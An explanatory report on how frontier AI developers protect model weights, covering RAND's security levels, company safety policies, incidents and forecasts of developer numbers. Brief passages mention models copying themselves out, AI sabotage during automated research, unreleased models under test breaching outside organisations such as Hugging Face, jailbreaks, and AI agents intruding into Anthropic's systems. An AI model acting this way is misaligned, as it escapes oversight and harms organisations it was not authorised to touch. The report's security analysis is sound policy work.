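# How security obligations should scale as the number of frontier AI developers grows

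## What must a frontier developer protect, and what does security lab by lab mean?

Frontier AI developers are organisations, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. Each holds files that would let a thief run its most capable models outside its control, and each decides largely for itself how to protect them. Governments have begun to regulate this protection, but the companies still decide most of the details. This approach developed when only a handful of firms could train such models, and how it should change as more firms reach the frontier is an open question. Answering it requires some knowledge of what the firms are protecting and how they choose their level of security.

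### Model weights

The most valuable of these files contain the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. During training, a program repeatedly makes a prediction, compares it with the data and adjusts the numbers slightly. The finished model uses those numbers to calculate its answer to a question. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, put weights ahead of a developer's other secrets partly because training a model costs far more than running it. The report used estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, equivalent to about 750 words). Those prices are old, but a thief today still avoids paying for data collection,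 research and training. The thief must pay to run the model and needs some knowledge of its architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. RAND's researchers thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

A developer can't disable stolen weights the way a company can change a stolen password, because the copy runs entirely on the thief's machines, and the thief can pass it on. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

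A stolen model is also more dangerous than the same model behind a company's website. The developer can filter questions and answers, have staff watch for abuse, and close accounts, but none of these safeguards apply to a stolen copy. Other safeguards come from training the model to refuse certain requests, and anyone who can alter the weights can train the refusals away. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, gives this as the reason to protect the weights of a model that could help with severe harm. A duty to guard weights therefore makes sense only for models the developer has decided not to release. RAND saw no value in securing particular copies of an open-weight model, which anyone may download.

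### Other secrets and other harms

Besides its weights, a developer would not want to lose its source code, training data or algorithmic insights. Much of the training data, however, comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems materially better. They are found in code, documents and people's heads, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some can be passed on in a brief conversation.

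Weights are easier to guard than a model's architecture. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so moving them is slow and conspicuous. Most staff who use a model don't need to read the whole file, so a developer can have them work through a restricted interface. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers need to know it. RAND chose to focus on weights partly because they are easier to protect, so the vocabulary the field now borrows from RAND covers the protection of only that one asset.

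RAND's study covers only theft, in which someone copies the model. Google's security measures also address sabotage and the possibility that a model might copy itself out. Sabotage means changing the model in place, for instance when an insider tampers with the training data. Securing the weights does not stop a customer from getting dangerous help through ordinary access to a product. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate precautions against misuse of products and theft of weights. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, is harder to classify. RAND listed it among the ways to steal a model, but it uses the same output that paying customers receive.

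### RAND's five security levels

To build their framework, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. They listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories, which include software flaws, stolen credentials, compromised suppliers, bribery and physical break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these vectors somewhere in the real world.

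The researchers then graded attackers by operational capacity, meaning the skill, money, staff and access behind an operation, on a scale from OC1 to OC5. Each security level (SL) describes a system that can probably withstand the attacker of the same number:

- SL1 stops amateurs, along with more experienced hackers who fire off untargeted attacks and see what gives way.
- SL2 stops most professional but opportunistic attacks, in which a capable hacker makes a moderate effort and has no special interest in this victim.
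- SL3 stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the developer's own disgruntled employees.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, of a kind that the top countries can each mount more than 100 times a year.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The levels are cumulative, and each step up is harder than the last. RAND's sample systems have two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4, and eight at SL5. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

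The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 attacker. So when a company or a regulator invokes "SL4", it is clearer which attacker they mean than which defences would be enough. RAND said its lists of measures were meant to help security teams calibrate their own decisions and were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

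### How one developer decides

Under lab-by-lab security, each developer chooses, builds and runs its own protection, following its own policy or a rule addressed to it alone. RAND saw good reasons for this. A company knows things about its systems that it cannot responsibly tell outsiders, and defences have to fit the system they protect. But RAND also saw a weakness in relying on one security team, whose idiosyncratic view can have consequences far beyond the firm that employs it. A firm can reasonably set its own standard when it stands to lose only its own money, but that reasoning is weaker when people outside the firm would bear much of the damage from a theft.

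Lab-by-lab security works through the safety policies that developers publish. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more later made the same promise. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025. Eleven of the twelve policies covered the security of model weights, and nine set capability thresholds.

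Version 3.1 of Google's policy, dated 17 April 2026, starts from what Google calls critical capability levels. Each level is the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. Google tests a new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company, and tests later versions if they are meaningfully more capable. Because the tests happen at intervals, Google also sets an alert threshold below each level to catch a model that might reach the level before the next round. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses it more closely, possibly with outside experts, and prepares a response plan. If the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may consist of moving the threshold.

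For a model that does reach a critical level, Google recommends a degree of security and gives its reason.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help actors with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Help substantially with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | Defenders can adapt, and stronger security would hold back innovation |
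| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | 2+ | The harm builds slowly and society has other defences |
| Speed up AI progress well beyond its historical rate | 3 | A thief could advance faster to more powerful models |
| Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computers could soon have far stronger AI |

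The numbers follow RAND's, except for "2+", an intermediate level Google added, which means SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of concrete measures, so another company could cite the same level and use quite different controls. Google adds that its actual security may often exceed the recommendation, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), has described applying some protections before a model reaches any threshold.

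Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) applies this process, assessing the model against the critical levels one domain at a time. It reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, which bears directly on the threshold for level 3.

Google defines the thresholds, runs most of the tests, and decides through its own governance bodies whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the 2+ standard but objects that Google relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. The objection seems fair, particularly since Google's own framework does not make the recommended levels binding. Google may accept weaker security if it considers it adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models to the same level, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights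 openly outweigh the risks.

A developer can also rewrite the policy. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023. The May 2025 version amended a footnote so that the security standard Anthropic was then preparing to meet no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Revision is often the right response to new evidence, and a policy frozen in 2023 would be close to useless now, but it means outsiders can rely only on the current version.

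### Who can hold a developer to its word

A security obligation is a duty to protect models or related secrets, and how binding it is depends on its source. Developers imposed the policies described so far on themselves. Anthropic calls its own policy "voluntary". If the company fell short of a purely voluntary promise, the pressure to do better would come from its staff, its board and concern for its reputation.

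Contracts create a second kind of duty. A developer that lets another company host or distribute its model has to worry about that company's security as well as its own. The *Issue Brief* on basic security practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws on member firms' methods and recommends a licence agreement that extends the developer's controls to the distributor's systems. Contracts can also require a developer to comply with SOC 2, a general standard for auditing how a firm handles data. These duties are owed to the other party to the contract, and the public usually has no say in enforcing them.

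Legal duties are newer. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. (Laws differ on who counts as a frontier developer.) In Europe, developers that sign the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act commit to defining measurable tiers of risk for their models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves both regimes. OpenAI (2026) also keeps its Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements.

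California requires a developer to have thresholds and follow its own framework, but lets the developer choose the thresholds. The distinction between voluntary and legal obligations is therefore less sharp than it looks, since a statute of this kind gives lab-by-lab security legal force without replacing it.

### From five developers to fifty

Companies have started to doubt how much one firm's protection can achieve. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic used to commit to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It dropped that approach in February 2026, in an update that Williams and Freund call the policy's most significant yet (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). The current version, 3.4, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic thinks the industry probably needs security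 at about RAND's SL4 for models that could stand in for the scarce specialists needed to develop new biological weapons, or that could automate the work of top research teams. It declines to promise this level of security unilaterally. It explains this as a collective action problem, because the overall risk depends on many developers, and if the careful ones stop to build defences, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

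This argument is a good one, at least where models are close substitutes, because a thief who wants a capability needs only one copy and can take it from the developer with the weakest security. A company that is loosening a promise does have an obvious interest in the argument, but Google, whose policy is structured differently, reaches the same view. It writes that its recommended levels will work only if the entire frontier field applies them. The exception in that policy for matching other developers' security adds a further difficulty, because each new developer with a comparable model and weaker defences gives the others a reason to do less. Such a developer is more likely to exist as the number of developers grows.

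RAND estimated how feasible each attack is as a single operation, and noted that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. Each frontier developer's security team has to set sensible thresholds, test honestly and pay for defences that may have to withstand a state. With twenty or fifty developers instead of five, more teams have to do all of this, many of them smaller and newer to the work, and a failure at any one could put a dangerous model permanently into circulation. Can each developer still be left to design its own protection as the number grows, and if not, which duties should change and who should take them on?

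## How well do today's leading developers protect their models?

Lab-by-lab security is easiest with today's frontier companies, because they are few and can afford good security teams. None publishes enough detail for outsiders to grade its defences, so public estimates are informed guesses. One came in May 2025 from Lisa Thiergart, co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to work out how AI companies could reach RAND's highest security level. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind.

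If that estimate was right, most of them would probably have lost their weights to a leading state that made a serious attempt to steal them. The estimate is eighteen months old. Anthropic, at least, has strengthened its defences since then, though attackers now have better AI too.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise

The three companies differ in how precisely they name the attackers they expect to stop. Each company makes the final judgment itself.

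| Developer | Attackers it aims to stop | When | Who decides that security is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most non-state attackers, and states that hack broadly without targeting it | Since May 2025, with further hardening due by July 2027 | The chief executive and a designated safety officer |
| OpenAI | None named in its 2025 framework | Before release at its "High" threshold, during development at "Critical" | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee |
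| Google | RAND levels 2+ to 4, depending on the model | When a model reaches a critical capability level | Google's own governance bodies |

Anthropic's current protections date from its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4. In October 2024, the company had listed the controls it planned. It intended to give staff only temporary access to model weights, with a colleague's approval each time, and to plant fake weights that would expose an intruder who touched them.

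In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a set of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The goal isn't tied to a RAND security level, and Anthropic has redacted parts of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic also thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, which is one of the points at which it believes the industry needs roughly SL4. It could therefore finish the improvements after the models that most need protection have arrived.

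OpenAI explains how it decides on safeguards more clearly than which attackers those safeguards should stop. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Thiergart noted in 2025 that China seemed to be releasing the weights of most of its models openly. Open release leaves little to steal, but a developer would still have to prevent sabotage during training.

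Outside checks are limited even at Anthropic, which has written the most about them. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report only if a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits information that matters to the assessment. It also commissions a roughly annual third-party check of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its security works. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, has been able to request an outside review. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 risk report and urges it to do so next time.

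### Promises loosened

The insider exception in Anthropic's 2025 standard took effect in the same month as the standard. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic said the standard was mainly meant to stop people from using its models to make biological or chemical weapons. That danger depends on large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought more likely through a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also said that few employees could steal weights, so they didn't change the risk much. For automated research, its concern was sabotage by the AI itself.

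The first reason holds only if the thief keeps the stolen weights private, since posting them online would give large numbers of users an unguarded model. The second reason is also weaker than it seems, because an outsider can gain an insider's access through stolen credentials or bribery. Anthropic did at least state the exception openly, which is better than setting a standard that names no attackers.

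Some critics doubt that Anthropic meets even the narrower standard. That standard covers attacks by corporate espionage teams, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* includes teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon in that category. All three companies sell computing capacity to AI companies, so a determined team at one of them could start much closer to a model than an ordinary hacker could. The argument rests on the policy's wording, and outsiders can't settle it without access to Anthropic's controls.

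*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February 2026 rewrite, makes the broader complaint that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Three months after the rewrite, the company also changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic concedes in its August report that its models may give threat actors significant help but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the revision would better track the threat it was concerned about, and that may be so. But this is the other threshold at which Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry, and under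 the old wording it might well have had to announce that its models had crossed that threshold.

### What intruders have reached

In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral sells AI security tools and was founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that the agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, going through business software made by other companies. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report security flaws.

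Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it quite differently from Cathedral. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *Washington Post*'s coverage, gives both accounts. Anthropic said Cathedral spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before reaching a limited part of the company's sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and basic account records. It said Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of the AI systems or the model weights. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had found no sign of anyone else using the same flaws.

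The two companies also disagree about what the intrusion means. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for American firms, because weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the bounty's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the *Post*'s invitation. 凤凰网 reports that he considered the problem real and significant, and thought that connected third-party applications are a problem for every company but that Anthropic could have managed them better.

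Stamos's view seems the most reasonable of the three. The weights stayed out of reach, which is the right outcome for a developer that has put its strongest defences around them. But the Slack messages included discussions of advanced models, which can reveal algorithmic insights that RAND's levels don't cover. Anthropic's own policy also lists central control of third-party applications as an example of the precautions it recommends at its lowest threshold. A start-up's failed attempts over a few days are weak evidence of how Anthropic's core systems would fare against a state.

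Cathedral's use of AI agents also matters because agents can cheaply supply some of an attacker's skill and labour, so a small group may now be able to do work that once took a larger one. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for AI hacking ability. Yet *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on that document, finds that hacking ability drove more of its changes than any other subject, including changes to the appendix on protecting weights.

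Insiders are the other concern. An OpenAI engineer arrested on 9 October 2026 is accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room and has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). Thiergart described an earlier case that also involved secrets other than weights, in which a Google engineer left with more than 500 documents on chip design.

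Some recent incidents began with the models themselves. An OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models under test got into real organisations' systems. A developer therefore has to guard against its own models as well as thieves, with much the same staff and tools.

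### What the top level would demand

The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach Security Level 5 (SL5). In March 2026 the group issued a first draft of the requirements for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to spend it. It is written mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, whose best models would earn more doing research in-house than serving customers.

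The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes its draft as 43 controls in 10 families. The draft supplements an existing US government catalogue of security controls and covers only the measures that take years to prepare. A company would also need most of the controls that high-security government systems already use.

The weights would sit in what the draft calls weight enclaves, isolated networks that each occupy a single building. The connection out of an enclave would be physically too narrow to move the weights through, even if every other defence had failed. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run inside. Researchers would do most of their experiments on a larger network around the enclaves, which would have no connection to the internet.

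One reason for developers to start early is that secure rooms take time to build. The rooms need an unbroken shell of walls, floor and ceiling, with shielding to stop electromagnetic signals from leaking out. They would have no wireless devices, and no windows except where safety codes require them. Companies have to design much of this in from the beginning, so they can't convert an ordinary data centre in a few weeks.

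Improving chip security takes even longer. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial chips aren't designed to resist physical attack. Manufacturers need years to add such features, and customers can influence them only before the design is final.

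Staff may be the hardest part of protecting models. The draft sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity, with more vetting and monitoring at each, and requires two people from the top level to be present in the most secure rooms at all times. It describes this as the closest a private company can get to government clearance, but says it may not be enough. Thiergart argued that companies can't simply adopt the government's system because official clearance is too slow, many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and strict compartments between teams would reduce productivity too much.

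The aim is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. That is a year or more after early 2027, Anthropic's date for automated research, and the task force expects automated research to come first unless something changes. MATS, a research training programme, reports that Thiergart's team is already prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

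In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, and it postponed the first phase of its project by four and a half months so that staff could work on more general hardening. By October it had built a prototype, mostly to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, but had done little work on matching physical controls. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to do this work across hardware, software, personnel and facilities, so that each company would not have to do it alone.

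### Competition and the value of the weights

Security takes a developer's money and slows its research, while much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise be harmed by a stolen model. Customers can't see how good the security is, so they are unlikely to pay extra for it. A company that slows its research to improve security may fall behind one that doesn't. The costs can be large. OpenAI's new monitoring of its own models takes about a fifth of the computing power involved, and eWeek expects such overheads to reduce profit margins and make it harder for newcomers to build frontier models.

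Leading developers have reason to protect their model weights without being told to, because the weights are among the most valuable property they own. But they have concentrated on the thieves who would hurt them commercially, such as criminal groups and industrial spies.

The incentive probably weakens above about SL3, though. If a state quietly copies a model for weapons work or its own research, the developer may lose no customers, however much harm the state does. A model also loses commercial value once its successor is on sale, but any use it has in weapons work remains. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on defending against states and stop guarding old models too soon.

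Competition could push standards up if developers could see each other's security. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more expensive to adopt. It also promises to delay its most capable models if necessary to match its competitors' protections, provided it has strong evidence that all those competitors have contained the risk. But it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether such conditions hold. Thiergart suggested that governments change companies' incentives directly, for instance by offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to those that reach a given level of security.

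### What a newcomer could reach

A new frontier developer with less money should be able to reach SL2. It can rent computers in a data centre that already has guards and tested controls. A young company also has fewer systems to protect and can restrict access to weights from the start, before its researchers get used to looser access. But developers don't take these steps automatically. Thiergart thought some frontier developers were well behind their peers on security in 2025.

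SL3 is a reasonable but harder goal, because it requires defending against the company's own disgruntled employees. In a small firm a few engineers may control almost everything, which makes it difficult to require a second person's approval for every sensitive action. A newcomer that trains a model good enough to attract industrial spies could need SL3 before it has the staff to maintain those protections.

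A newcomer working alone is unlikely to get further than that. Monitoring costs grow with the amount of computing a company does, so a smaller developer pays less. But secure buildings, staff vetting and years of negotiation with chip makers are expensive however few models a company trains, and a small customer has little influence over a chip's design. A regulator that demanded SL4 from a newcomer today would be asking for more than Anthropic has been willing to promise unilaterally.

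## How many frontier developers are there, and how fast is the number growing?

The number of newcomers regulators will have to deal with depends on what counts as a frontier developer. In mid-2025, there were twelve frontier developers under one reasonable definition and two under another.

Much of the public data comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. It calls a model "frontier" if it was among the five largest by training compute when it came out. This definition is useful for following the technology, but it can't show growth in the number of frontier developers, because a top five always has five members. A fixed compute threshold can overstate growth, because computing gets cheaper every year and more companies pass the threshold even if nobody new catches up with the leaders.

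### Counting by training compute

Epoch AI searched recent releases, benchmark results and popular downloads for every public model that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It found 33 such models from 12 developers up to about mid-2025.

| Country | Developers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 26 |
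| China | ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu | 4 |
| France | Mistral | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | 1 |

These developers are varied. Aramco is a state-owned oil company, Huawei makes telecoms equipment and Nvidia designs chips, while Mistral, Inflection and xAI were start-ups.

The number of models has grown much more steadily than the number of developers. At the end of 2023, only OpenAI, Google and Inflection had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Eight more developers did so during 2024. In the first half of 2025, twelve more models passed that threshold, but the only new developer was Huawei, with its Pangu Ultra model.

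These counts are approximate because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch estimated it from benchmark scores where possible. For models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch also found 22 other models that might be above the compute threshold.

Only two models had an estimate above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch labelled the second estimate speculative.

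Any figure for late 2026 is an extrapolation. If one to four more developers have passed 10^25 FLOP every six months since the list ended, there are now about 15 to 25. That is a guess, but dividing the forecast number of models by the old ratio of models to developers would probably give too high a figure, because established companies keep releasing new models.

### Counting by closeness to the best

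Training Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Five developers on Epoch AI's list had trained a model within a factor of ten of that: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Over a year later, Epoch chose the same five for its estimates of computing capacity in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). By this measure, the leading group seems to have changed very little.

But compute is only a proxy for ability, and some developers get more ability from the same compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V2 model with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI's method, which estimates compute from benchmark scores, put the figure 4.6 times higher. The same method placed Qwen2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, above 10^25 FLOP, though the true figure was lower. Neither company is among the twelve. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in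 July 2025, also fell below 10^25 FLOP, judging by the model size and training data Moonshot published. Counting developers by performance would therefore add several Chinese companies, which are months rather than years behind the leaders.

### Official counts

European law should lead to an official number. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold. The Commission must then publish and update a list of the models that pose systemic risk, according to the article's text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a list yet. In guidance on its new powers, it said that "most of the relevant providers" had signed its Code of Practice, but it didn't give a figure.

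Press reports give a larger number. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reported that the European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September 2026, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) put the number in the dozens. These figures are not reliable counts of frontier developers, because the requests covered copyright as well as safety and security, and the copyright rules apply to general-purpose models of all sizes. The Commission treats a language model as general-purpose from 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. At least 324 models had probably passed the 10^23 mark by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*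 noted that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not say which companies had received requests.

New York's RAISE Act gives a much smaller group, because it combines compute with revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous calendar year. Neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*. But *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among those that meet both tests. xAI almost certainly meets them too, because it now operates as part of SpaceX, whose revenue counts towards the total.

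New York will have its own count once large developers register with the state, which they must do by 1 January 2027. Until then, the evidence suggests that at least five developers are above 10^26 FLOP, and the revenue test doesn't seem to exclude any of them. The test would matter for a start-up that raised enough money to train a very large model before it had many customers.

### How Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models

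The most detailed public forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), counts models rather than developers. It works from the total amount of computing down to individual training runs, using data on 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch's database.

Kumar and Manning began with the growth of all AI computing, including the computing that serves customers. Training compute in the database had grown by a factor of 6.3 a year. For the *AI 2027* scenario, Romeo Dean forecast growth by a factor of 3.4 a year, from more chips, better chips and a rising share of chips devoted to AI work. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one, which comes to a factor of about 4.1 a year. They admit the weighting is subjective.

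They then assumed that training models for release takes 40 per cent of that computing in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, research experiments and other work.

They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, the share of compute spent on models up to a given size follows a simple rule:

A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's training compute as a fraction of the year's largest run, and A(m) is the share of all training compute spent on models of that size or smaller. The exponent k has stayed close to 1. When k is exactly 1, models trained with less than a tenth of the largest run's compute account for 10 per cent of all training compute, and larger models account for the other 90 per cent.

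For the last step, they assumed that the largest run used between 5 and 50 per cent of the year's training compute, with smaller shares more likely. A program then drew models at random within each size class until it had used up that class's compute. They ran the program 1,000 times and counted the models above each threshold. The table gives the median count and, in brackets, the range that contained 90 per cent of the results.

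| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year-end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year-end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by year-end | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

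The first three rows use absolute compute thresholds, and each year adds more models than the year before. The last row uses a frontier-connected threshold, which rises with the largest training run so far, and the number of models hardly changes.

The results for absolute thresholds depend a good deal on the assumptions. If smaller models get a larger share of the compute than the database suggests, the 2028 median for 10^25 FLOP rises from 165 to 359. If the biggest run is equally likely to get a larger or smaller share, the median falls to 137. The true number could be above the median in any case, because Epoch's database leaves out many less prominent models, especially those far from the frontier.

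Kumar and Manning also applied their method to the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90 per cent range. But they had used data from those same years to build the method, so this is weaker evidence that its forecasts are reliable. Epoch AI's own forecast, which starts from spending on the largest computing cluster, is similar, at around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. It uses the same database, though, so the two forecasts could share the same errors.

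### How many developers can train at the top?

The largest run's share of training compute is also a measure of concentration. If the largest run takes 50 per cent of the compute used to train a year's released models, at most two developers can train at that scale, while a share of 5 per cent leaves room for up to twenty. These limits assume that no developer trains more than one such model.

In Kumar and Manning's figures, the share of a year's training compute used by one large model varies widely. OpenAI's GPT-3 used 46 per cent in 2020, and Google's Minerva used 15 per cent in 2022. Gemini Ultra used about 37 per cent in 2023, so there was enough compute for two developers to train at that scale. The largest model of 2024 used about 10 per cent, so there was enough for ten. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scales, and name xAI, Inflection and Mistral as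 examples of newcomers.

This share also explains why the frontier-connected count is so stable. Suppose a year's training compute is T and the largest run takes a share s of it. With k at 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run get 0.9T between them. A typical model in that class is about a third the size of the largest, or roughly 0.32sT. Dividing one by the other gives:

N ≈ 0.9T ÷ 0.32sT ≈ 2.8 ÷ s

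Total compute cancels out of the calculation, so the number of models near the frontier doesn't depend on how much computing the world has. It is about 6 when the largest training run takes half the compute and about 57 when it takes a twentieth. Kumar and Manning drew this share from the same range every year, so their method was bound to forecast a roughly constant number. Their forecast of 14 to 16 models a year follows from assuming that the share will stay within its historical range.

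Past data give that assumption some support. The database has 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, with no clear trend. Epoch AI is less confident about the future. Its central scenario has 11 such models in 2030, but its full range runs from 3 to 56.

Estimating the number of developers from these model counts also requires guessing how many models each developer will produce. The mid-2025 list had nearly three models above 10^25 FLOP per developer. At that ratio, 165 models by the end of 2028 would mean about 60 developers. At five models per developer, there would be 33. The 15 or so models a year near the frontier could easily come from fewer than ten companies.

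### The forecast so far

The forecast for 10^25 FLOP was close at first. It put the count at 23 at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later, which implies about 34 in mid-2025, and Epoch found 33.

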